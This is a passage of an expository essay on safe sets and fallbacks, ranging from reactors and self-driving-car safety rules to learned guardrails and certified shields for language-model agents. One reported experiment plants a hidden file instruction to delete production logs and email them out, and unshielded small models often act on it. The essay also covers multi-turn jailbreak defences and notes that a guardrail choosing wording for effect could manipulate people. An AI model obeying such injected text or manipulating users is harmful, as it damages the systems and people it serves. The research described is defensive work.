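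Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards and backups that engineers understand thoroughly. They consider guaranteed-safe AI speculative, so their support for this architecture does not depend on the rest of that programme. They also note that perception limits the approach, because a guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of other vehicles and usually has to get them through machine learning. Bastani assumes accurate perception, and Agrawal and colleagues make a similar assumption, so neither addresses this problem.

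The fallback's reliability then limits the safety of the whole arrangement. Suppose an AI system needs verification every month, verification fails one month in twenty, and the fallback fails once in a thousand uses. Even if the AI system never causes harm while it is verified, the chance of a failure within ten years is about 0.6%. If the fallback fails once in ten uses, the chance is about 45%. Bloomfield and Rushby give less than one failure in a billion demands as the typical standard for computer-controlled physical systems, and they stress that testing alone cannot establish it.

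### What a safe mode must satisfy

A short certificate can rely on "shut down or transition to a safe mode" only if the safe mode meets several conditions.

1. The system can reach it, without breaking a constraint on the way, from every state in which it might be needed. The time taken to notice a problem and switch over counts as part of the journey.
2. The system can stay there indefinitely, or at least until it can reach another safe mode.
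3. It works under weaker assumptions than the main controller's guarantee, because it is most likely to be needed when those assumptions have failed.
4. The main controller cannot wear it out. If long descents overheat a car's brakes, brake temperature belongs in the state, and the monitor has to reject actions that leave the brakes too hot to stop the car.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures, such as a train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones. A halted train needs little further attention as long as the signals keep other trains away, but many systems need much more.

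In a nuclear reactor, control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel. A few hours later, the heat is still about 1% of full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat, that is 30 MW, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. "Shut down" is therefore not a control-invariant set. The safe set also has to require working cooling, water and usually a power supply, all of which an operator has to maintain for a long time.

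At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed. The tsunami then disabled the power supply for cooling, and three cores melted. Bloomfield and Rushby list Fukushima among accidents involving unexpected interactions between components, and observe that such accidents often result from drawing a system's boundary too narrowly. A certificate that treated inserted control rods as the final safe state would have drawn the boundary too narrowly too. A reactor with a week of generator fuel can stay in its safe mode for a week. After that, its safety depends on whether someone can deliver more fuel over roads that the same disaster may have destroyed.

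## Road traffic as a test with other people in the system

In the examples so far, the car was alone on the road, and a parked car could stay parked forever. On a real road, its safety also depends on other people, who respond to its behaviour and whose actions nobody can predict exactly. Engineers have therefore had to decide what a terminal set can guarantee when other people determine much of the next state.

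### States from which a collision is inevitable

In *Inevitable collision states*, the robotics researchers Fraichard and Asama (2004) defined such a state as one from which a robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. If avoiding collisions is the only constraint, these are exactly the states outside the viability kernel. The definition covers moving obstacles too, so whether a state is safe depends on where they will go. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* adapts a kernel algorithm to scenes with moving obstacles, but achieves safety for unlimited time in only two special cases.

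If a cautious engineer allows for everything that people could physically do, almost nothing is left in the kernel. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car in the middle of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. Any of them could swerve into it, and nothing the middle car does can rule this out. They write that the only way to avoid such positions is to stay in the parking lot, but even there someone could drive into the parked car.

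Robots that move through crowds have the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff, Althoff and colleagues) found that the set of inevitable collision states often becomes so large that the robot has to stop and wait in too many situations. The paper replaces the yes-or-no test with an estimated probability of collision, so the robot can keep moving if it accepts some risk. But risk accepted at every step accumulates, so this method doesn't give a set that the robot can stay in forever.

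Another option is a weaker guarantee called *passive motion safety*, which ensures only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. This suits a slow robot in a corridor better than a car in the fast lane, where being stopped is dangerous.

### Sets that are safe if others obey the rules

For road vehicles, a more useful guarantee is that the car will stay safe as long as other people drive legally. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff noted that nobody had systematically defined the safe states in which a vehicle's plans should end. They introduced *invariably safe sets*, regions in which a vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. Their method computes a close inner approximation of these sets, which may omit some safe states but should not include unsafe ones. Unlike a grid computation, its computation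 time grows only in proportion to the number of other road users.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) builds this idea into a safety layer that can be added to any existing planner. The planner proposes a trajectory. The layer predicts everywhere other road users could go if they behaved legally, allowing for measurement errors, and checks that the trajectory avoids those places. It also looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off the proposed one and ends in an invariably safe set. If either step fails, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has, as in the runtime switching described in the previous section.

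They call the resulting property *legal safety*, which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. In tests on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that did not account for other road users. Althoff told the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in 2020 that the layer did not reduce driving performance and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies. Pek and Althoff have also run a real-time version on a BMW 7-series test car.

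The unaware planner makes this a severe test of the layer, because the layer alone had to avoid people. The recordings are a weaker test of the assumptions about those people, because a recorded road user can't, for instance, be confused by an odd manoeuvre and brake in the wrong place.

A verified plan may no longer be safe if somebody breaks a rule halfway through a manoeuvre. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* deals with this by marking two points on a planned trajectory. A car overtaking a lorry can drop back behind it until the *point of no return*, and can certainly pull in ahead after the *point of guaranteed arrival*. Between these points, the car depends on the oncoming driver behaving as assumed, so the method tries to make that stretch as short as possible before the car sets off. Outside that stretch, the car is always in a set where it can stay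 safe, or able to reach one.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye wanted rules simple enough for regulators to adopt. They had given up on proving safety through test driving. They estimated that human driving leads to about one death per million hours, and that showing a car is a thousand times safer would take around 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator that predicts how people react to one driving style may be wrong about how they react to another.

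Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It formalises five rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you change lanes.
3. Do not force your way through just because you have priority.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

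The first rule needs a safe following distance. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it is assumed to be able to, while the rear car keeps accelerating for the ρ seconds it takes to respond. Let *v*ᵣ be the rear car's speed and *v*f the front car's speed. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* while responding and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*, which is larger than *b*.

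The rear car covers *v*ᵣρ + *a*ρ²/2 metres before it starts to brake. By then its speed is at most *v*ᵣ + *a*ρ, so it needs up to another (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) metres to stop. The front car stops in *v*f²/(2*B*) metres. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is always the slower one, because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the minimum safe distance is

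*d*min = *v*ᵣρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*f²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. With an instant response and a stationary obstacle, it reduces to the braking set's *v*²/(2*b*).

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Then

*d*min = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m.

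That is about a two-second gap. It depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Minimum safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 56.5 m |
| The rear car's brakes guarantee only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| The front car can stop dead | 65.4 m |

Under RSS, a gap below *d*min is dangerous and requires a *proper response*. The rear car may accelerate by at most *a* for ρ seconds, then must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is too small.

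The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over the journey. The car starts from a standstill and sets off only when the gap is safe. After any later moment when the gap is safe and no collision has happened, the gap either stays safe or at some point becomes too small. If it stays safe, no collision can follow, since two cars must get too close before they touch. If it becomes too small, the car is at the minimum distance when that happens, and the formula was derived so that a proper response begun at that distance avoids a collision. The response ends with a safe gap or a stop, and a stopped car waits for a safe gap before moving, so the same argument applies to the next stretch of the journey.

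A robust control-invariant set must include both the distances above *d*min and the states the car passes through while responding, because the gap can fall below the minimum during a response. The state must also include a clock that records how much of the half-second is left. The argument resembles the shifted plan in that a proper response is always available.

Having many cars on the road could have broken the proof, because the overlap of two control-invariant sets may not be control-invariant. The action that keeps the car in one set may take it out of the other. RSS avoids this conflict on a single lane because each car in front only sets an upper limit on acceleration, so a car that obeys the lowest limit obeys them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the conflict could return if cars also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because a driver might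 then have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

### What the guarantee leaves to other people

Suppose the rear car keeps exactly 40.4 m away and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The rear car responds as RSS requires, but it needs 5 m more than it has to stop, and it hits the stationary front car at about 6 m/s. The proof is still correct, because it covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less.

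A designer can allow for harder braking by the car ahead, but everyone then has to leave more room. If cars are 4.5 m long and keep the minimum distance, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,600 cars an hour. If every driver allows for the car ahead stopping instantly, it carries about 1,030. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the limits by listing what a human or robotic driver is entitled to assume about others.

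The RSS guarantee is also limited. A car that follows RSS should never *cause* an accident, but others may still crash into it. The proof rules out all accidents only if everybody keeps to the limits and responds properly, a situation the RSS paper calls "utopia". Limiting the guarantee makes a proof possible because it no longer has to cover the swerving neighbours that left the kernel empty, though a passenger may reasonably care less about who was responsible for a crash.

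Critics of provable safety make the broader objection that a proof covers only the situations in its model, while an open world keeps producing others, such as new kinds of scooter, a toddler, a kangaroo, or a road layout that the software misreads although every sensor works. They argue that the car would have to recognise everything it had never seen before to know when it had left the model, and nobody can guarantee that. Some critics add that RSS describes a toy world in which pedestrians also follow rules. Its defenders answer that the claim was always conditional, and that explicit assumptions are an advantage because engineers can check them, monitor them and try to need fewer. One suggestion was to rename the field "provable safety modulo assumptions".

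Part of this has been done for RSS. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal proof of the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion. The proof also applies to Python code generated from the model, and monitors derived from the same model check whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes.

How much a monitor helps depends on how quickly an assumption fails. If rain cuts the car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the required gap rises to 58.8 m. A car that detects the rain can drop back, and is at risk only until it has. But when the front car brakes hard, the car behind can detect it only once the missing 5 m are already needed. The critics are right that nobody can prove safety in an open world. The defenders' reply works for assumptions that fail slowly enough for the car to reach a smaller safe set, provided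 someone thought to monitor them.

In each of these methods, the car stops as a last resort. Two incidents in San Francisco show what can happen when driverless cars do this.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

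| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking at once would still avoid her |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see it already pulling over |
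| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either kept the car still after a collision or pulled it out of traffic, depending on the type of impact. It misclassified this impact as a side collision and pulled the car over. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the updated software would have kept the car still. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, repeated this account in its *ODI Resume* (2025) when it closed its investigation. Cruise had ceased operations by then.

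The first stop was already terrible for the pedestrian, but it was much better than what followed. The final stop wasn't safe for her either, because a tyre came to rest on her leg. The vehicle was in no danger in either position. A car at the kerb is better for other traffic than one in a lane, so the pullover helped other road users while harming the pedestrian. Stopping at the kerb was a safe goal only if nobody was under the car, and the software had this wrong.

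The car was trying to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman warns that the name is misleading. In SAE J3016, the industry document that defines it, the term means a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. The definition also doesn't cover danger on the way to the stop. The car would have gone further, perhaps 100 feet, if it had not detected a slipping wheel and slowed down. It still had not recognised that it had trapped someone.

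The fallback relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. Cruise estimated that such a collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal the fault. The car restarted a twentieth of a second after stopping, and Koopman argues that it should have stayed still at least until a remote operator allowed it to move.

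### The Waymo cars that waited

Two years later, driverless cars in the same city caused trouble by doing roughly that. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood waiting in already congested streets.

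The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This figure probably refers to stoppages rather than separate cars, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars. Officials quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* also spoke of nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. According to SFCTA, at least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

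Each car's decision to wait was defensible. A passenger in a stationary car was in little danger from the car itself, and the risk was mostly of a low-speed bump from other drivers, who had no signals either. But the stopped cars made the road network unsafe, which endangered people who were nowhere near a Waymo. Traffic can flow around one car waiting at a junction, but when hundreds waited at once, they blocked the free road that one another's safety cases relied on.

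Any staffing plan that treats requests for help as independent also fails in a power cut. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose, for illustration, that all 70 served 1,000 cars in San Francisco and each request took a minute. If every moving car asked for help once in 20 minutes, about 50 cars would be stopped at any time, all of them being helped. If every moving car asked twice as often, the operators could not keep up, and the number of stopped cars would settle at about 300, six times as many, with an average stop of more than four minutes.

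Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded too, and one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, so a fallback that depends on a remote worker is weakest just when the cars need it. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over, park and return to their depots in waves. Parking off the carriageway is a much better terminal set for a fleet than waiting at a junction, but a car has to be able to get through the jam to reach it.

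In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing them may have required moving particular cars first. He suggests that this is hard for systems that treat each vehicle as independent. For four years he has been pressing for a minimum standard that a stopped state must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't may not deserve to be classified as "level 4", meaning able to handle its own failures without a person.

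Koopman's advice to wait for a human can be reconciled with the San Francisco jams because they involve different situations. A car that may have someone underneath it should stay still, whereas one at a dark traffic light should clear the junction. No single fallback does both, so the car has to choose between them using perception that may itself have failed. RSS could combine its following-distance constraints because they all required the car to slow down, but keeping the road open requires it to keep moving.

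### Rules on stopping in 2026

California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, set a deadline of 1 July 2026 for a phone line that connects first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. That addresses the 53-minute hold, but it would help less when the operator can't move the car. A deputy fire chief told the March 2026 hearing on the blackout that this sometimes happens. City officials also asked Waymo to build their "avoid the area" notices into its software, but its representative would not commit to this at the hearing.

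Three days after the deadline, Waymo cars blocked traffic again, although there was no power cut. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) describes how they stopped in travel lanes after the Fourth of July fireworks and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Waymo had by then updated its cars for dark traffic lights, but this time the trouble was crowds and heavy traffic. Lurie asked the state to make companies prove, before deployment, that their cars can cope with large events. To prevent a repeat, such a standard would have to cover how many cars can stop at once and where, since a fleet can block a street even when every car in it meets a rule written for one vehicle.

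## Learned safe sets for AI agents and conversations

The safety proofs for cars allow other drivers to do anything within a stated limit. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes treating users of AI systems the same way. In one example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn, and the chatbot says to put the kernels in a bowl, cover it and microwave it. Each reply is harmless as text, but if the child uses a metal bowl, it may start a fire. The chatbot made its mistake several messages earlier, when it didn't specify a microwave-safe bowl. A filter that judges one reply at a time can miss this mistake because the harm comes later.

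### A person and a chatbot as one system

Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times. Their state has three parts:

- *s*, the state of the world, such as what the bowl is made of;
- *h*, the person's beliefs and intentions;
- *z*, the AI system's internal representation of the interaction, such as the numbers in which a language model encodes the conversation.

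The AI system acts by choosing words or carrying out operations such as a purchase. The person acts by replying, rating an answer or doing something outside the chat.

The AI system has direct access only to *z*, so the safe set has to be a set of values of *z*. Instead of modeling the person, designers supply a set *A*(*z*) of actions the person might take, given what the AI system knows. This set can include everything a person could do, or leave out knowingly reckless acts. The true failure set contains the combinations of *s* and *h* in which a critical need goes unmet, for example because the person is injured or financially ruined. Because the AI system can't observe *s* and *h* directly, it uses an *inferred failure set* *F*, the values of *z* at which it estimates that such a failure may have happened.

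The safe set is the largest robust control-invariant set of values of *z* outside *F*, with the person's actions in *A*(*z*) as the disturbance. Let *m*(*z*) be a margin that is negative inside *F*. The *safety value* *V*(*z*) is the smallest margin that ever occurs, starting from *z*, when the AI system does its best and the person does the worst that *A* allows. The safe set consists of all *z* with *V*(*z*) ≥ 0.

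Bajcsy and Fisac then add a monitor and a fallback, as in the runtime architectures for robots. They prove that the system never enters *F* if it starts in a state that the monitor accepts and the person stays within *A*. Any fallback can be used, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether it will work.

The theorem protects people only as well as *F* describes harm. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a chatbot may not detect the psychological effect of a racist remark. Such a chatbot could satisfy the theorem while hurting its users. They suggest four sources for *F*: designers' rules, common sense, what users say about themselves (such as an allergy), and needs that the system infers from behaviour.

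The set *A* is also hard to choose. If it contains every possible action, there may be no safe state, as with the car surrounded by traffic on a motorway, because a child can microwave a metal bowl whatever the chatbot says. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model for varied hypothetical replies, but a sample of replies doesn't bound what a real person will do. They accept that the approximate nature of generative AI "will likely limit us to statistical assurances in the foreseeable future", and such assurances would still allow rare disasters.

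### A guardrail that learns from outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents a guardrail of this kind for *language-model agents*, systems in which a language model chooses actions such as clicking a button. The guardrail, ReGuard, replaces an output that looks dangerous with a safer action, whereas most guardrails block it.

One of their tasks shows why timing matters. A shopping agent has to bring a $469.89 cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five of its seven items. An unprotected Llama model with 8 billion parameters first removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. It had two removals left, but removing the two most expensive remaining items would still have left $50.99 in the cart. The model had therefore left the viability kernel two steps before checkout, and its final cart cost $118.98.

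ReGuard is a small language model with 1 billion parameters. It receives a text description of the situation and encodes it as a sequence of vectors, which serves as the *latent state* *z*. A language model normally gives each possible next word or symbol a score for how well it fits. Pandya and colleagues retrain those scores to estimate the safety value *Q*(*z*, *a*) of each action *a*. After each simulated action, the simulator reports the margin *m*′ in the new state, and training moves *Q*(*z*, *a*) towards

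(1 − γ)*m*′ + γ min{*m*′, best *Q* in the new state}.

Because of the minimum, an action gets a low value if every option in the state it leads to has a negative value, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. When the guardrail is in use, ReGuard lets an action with a positive value go ahead and otherwise substitutes one that it rates as safer.

The factor γ, set to 0.99, makes training converge but also limits how far ahead the guardrail can detect failure. If the margin stays at 1 for *n* steps before an unavoidable failure with margin −1, the value is 1 − 2(0.99)ⁿ. This is positive once *n* reaches 69, so the guardrail would treat the state as safe despite the coming failure.

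This makes little difference in the driving task, where a typical run needs about 18 steps. A simulated car moves at constant speed past two fixed obstacles. Every half-second, the model reads a description and chooses left, right or straight. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In the first test, each system steered throughout.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
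|---|---|---|
| Guardrail given the exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained one action at a time to copy that guardrail | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained one action at a time, with a language model as judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

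The bottom five systems were not trained on the task, and they might do better with newer models or more reasoning. The large gap between the two systems trained one action at a time suggests that the quality of the judge matters a lot. The version of the study that Pandya and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI has the same figures, so it adds no independent evidence.

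Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard on three Llama agents, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, letting it intervene only when its monitor predicted failure. All three agents succeeded most often with ReGuard. The comparison was a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, trained to recognise actions that cause a crash in the next step. That classifier had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm, and a real car cannot stop that way. Giving it a recovery policy barely raised the success rate, because its warnings came too late.

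In the shopping task, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget. GPT-4o also did so for seven without special training, and the three small Llama models did so for four or five.

In a third task the guardrail could only give advice, in full sentences, to a simulated driver played by another language model.

| When ReGuard advised | Simulated driver | Success without and with ReGuard | Failure without and with ReGuard |
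|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | Ordinary | 82.4%, 84.9% | 16.6%, 15.1% |
| At every step | Heeds only urgent advice | 42.9%, 53.3% | 56.7%, 46.5% |
| When the monitor predicted danger | Ordinary | 44.9%, 64.2% | 54.7%, 25.4% |
| When the monitor predicted danger | Heeds only urgent advice | 26.4%, 41.6% | 67.8%, 57.1% |

In the first two rows, "without" means advice from the same small model before training, and in the last two it means no advice. The prompt told ReGuard the correct steering action, so the task tested only whether it could find persuasive wording. With the driver who wanted urgency, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the instruction in capitals. Persuasive wording is welcome when the advice is right, but a system that selects sentences for their effect on the listener could also manipulate people. Bajcsy and Fisac raise this risk about their own framework.

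### Why a learned value is not an invariant set

The most important result in the driving study is that the monitor flagged as unsafe only 56% of the proposed actions from which ReGuard's own recovery policy would have failed. It was far better at predicting whether an ideal fallback could still save the car, scoring 0.99 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. So it had learned the viability kernel quite well, but not which states its own fallback could recover from. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor overestimates the fallback.

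Research on robots that steer by camera suggests one reason. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that values learned only from a safety policy's behaviour are inaccurate for the main controller's actions, which a filter has to evaluate. When the margin comes from a classifier that sorts states into safe and unsafe, the learned value also tends to jump at the boundary, so it gives little warning as the system approaches.

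The equations in both papers by Bajcsy, Fisac and their colleagues also average over what the AI system might observe next. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 10% chance of −1, the average is 0.8, and the action can count as safe. Conversations have this kind of randomness, unlike the driving simulation.

The latent state may omit important information. An exact state for a language model includes its stored record of the text so far, which grows with every word. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, discard this record to get a state of fixed size that they can analyse. If an agent received permission to delete files an hour ago and the fixed-size state no longer reflects it, no safe set defined on that state can distinguish this situation from one where permission was never given, even though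 the two need different treatment.

Finally, the guardrail learns what failure is from a simulator. A simulator can easily measure the distance to an obstacle or add up the prices in a shopping cart, but no existing simulator can measure whether a month of conversations has left someone worse off. Pandya and colleagues write that getting reliable outcome signals from simulators "remains an open challenge for many agentic domains", and that their guardrails work for one fixed safety specification.

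### Barrier functions for conversations

A *barrier function* gives each state a number that is at least zero in the safe set, and a controller avoids actions that would push the number below zero. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) train a neural network as a barrier function for conversations, to stop users from leading a model towards forbidden content over several messages. They claim "invariant safety" for the result.

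That claim is hard to accept in its strict sense. A robust invariant set would have to withstand every message a user could send, including kinds of attack that were not in the training data. According to *TRACE* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, the barrier was trained on four kinds of attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses learned barriers to nudge a model's internal activations towards regions associated with safe answers. Replacing its neural barriers with linear ones more than tripled the rate of harmful responses, from 0.86 to 2.89. The paper leaves robustness improvements and adaptive attackers to future work.

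If the only constraint is that the chatbot must never output forbidden text, an invariant set is easy to find, because the chatbot can refuse every request from then on. The hard part is recognising forbidden text. If the constraint concerns what happens to the user, refusal may not be enough. For example, if a child has already put a metal bowl in the microwave, a chatbot that goes silent does nothing to prevent a fire.

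### A certificate for tool-using agents

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) gets much closer to a real guarantee by using a far smaller state. Engineers describe the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent can write files" and "an irreversible call has happened". A *shield* lists which kinds of tool call the agent may make in each state. The agent can always call HALT, which hands control to a person.

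For each state and call, engineers list every state that could follow and estimate the probabilities from logs of past runs. The method then considers all probabilities reasonably consistent with the data. For a call with two possible results, in a system with about a hundred combinations of state and call, 4,000 observations fix each probability to within about three percentage points at 95% confidence. If a call has too little data, the method allows any listed result to have any probability.

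Let *V*₀ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. In each safe state, *V*ₖ is the highest expected value of *V*ₖ₋₁ across all permitted calls and plausible sets of probabilities. After *T* rounds, *V* at the starting state is an upper bound on the chance of harm within *T* calls. The bound holds for every controller that obeys the shield, so developers can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

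Baheri and Wei tested the certificate on a small grid where they could calculate the true risk. The certificate was 7.2%, and the worst possible controller caused harm 0.9% of the time. They repeated the test with 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certificate every time.

Baheri and Wei's second experiment used a simulated file system in which the agent had to obtain confirmation before changing a production file. The logs, from a careful agent, contained no accidents. A simpler method, which treated the observed frequencies as exact, certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and a hostile controller then did harm in every test. Baheri and Wei's shield forbade 4.2% of the combinations of state and call, and the hostile controller did no harm. Forbidding every combination that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs was also safe, but it ruled out 80.2%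 of them.

They then applied the shield to language models without refitting it. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Succeeded without shield | Succeeded with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
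| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

Across seven controllers and 1,050 runs, nothing unsafe happened when the shield was in use. The 3B model succeeded more often with the shield because it blocked the model's attempt to change permissions before getting confirmation, and when asked again, the model went back to get it. The tests used small models in a small sandbox, but the certificate doesn't depend on the model's size.

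It does depend on the yes-or-no facts, which must capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether earlier states help predict the next one. When they removed the fact that recorded confirmation, four of the seven combinations with enough data failed the test. But they stress that the test "can refute a predicate set, never certify one". The list of possible results must also be complete, so somebody has to have thought of each possible disaster, even if it never appears in the logs.

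The certificate also assumes that HALT is always safe. Under that assumption, every state that isn't already unsafe is recoverable, so the viability kernel is known before any calculation, and a shield that allows only HALT has zero risk. The assumption is reasonable for an agent editing one file, but it fails for an agent steering a car or one that has started processes that continue after it stops.

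The certificate covers only one task, which was ten calls long in the file-system test. If each task has a 7.2% bound on the chance of harm, as on the grid, the guaranteed chance of completing ten tasks without harm is only 47%. Each task also has to begin in a state that the bound covers, and an agent that keeps its write permission from the last task begins the next one in a different state. The calculation gives a bound for every state, so an operator could require each task to end in a state with a low bound, and those states would form a terminal set for the sequence of tasks.

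### When an uncertified set is still useful

A learned guardrail can still be useful where no certificate exists and stopping is dangerous. ReGuard failed in 18.8% of driving runs, only 5.6 percentage points more than a guardrail that knew the car's exact position. Bajcsy and Fisac expect such guardrails to improve as AI models improve. They also propose statistical methods that turn test results into high-confidence bounds. Those bounds are least reliable against users who adapt, because an attacker can look for situations the tests missed.

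Where a certified shield is available, developers can put the learned guardrail behind it. Baheri and Wei's bound covers every controller that obeys the shield, including a language model whose actions a guardrail sometimes replaces, and forbidding further actions cannot raise the bound. A guardrail mistake might then spoil a task or let through a harm that the yes-or-no facts don't describe, but it could not invalidate the certificate.

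## Power grids, fisheries and the climate

Power grids, fish stocks and the climate have no equivalent of a tool-using agent's HALT call, yet people try to keep all three within limits indefinitely. Grid operators do this by applying a rule every day. For fisheries and the climate, the safe sets exist mainly in mathematical models.

### The N-1 rule for power grids

The *N-1 rule* requires a grid with *N* components to keep working after the loss of any one of them. Suppose a city imports 900 MW over three lines that can each carry 500 MW. If one line fails, the other two carry 450 MW each, so the grid passes the test. With two lines left, the grid no longer passes, because losing another would put 900 MW on a line built for 500 MW. The operators therefore have to cut imports to 500 MW before another line fails, for example by starting local power stations that supply 400 MW.

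*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (European Commission, 2017) makes this rule law in the European Union. To be in the *normal* state, a grid must have sufficient reserves and keep its voltages, power flows and frequency within limits. It must also be able to stay within limits after any failure on a *contingency list*, once operators have taken remedial action. A grid is in the *alert* state if no limit has been broken yet but at least one listed failure would break one despite remedial action. The *emergency* state includes cases where a limit has already been broken.

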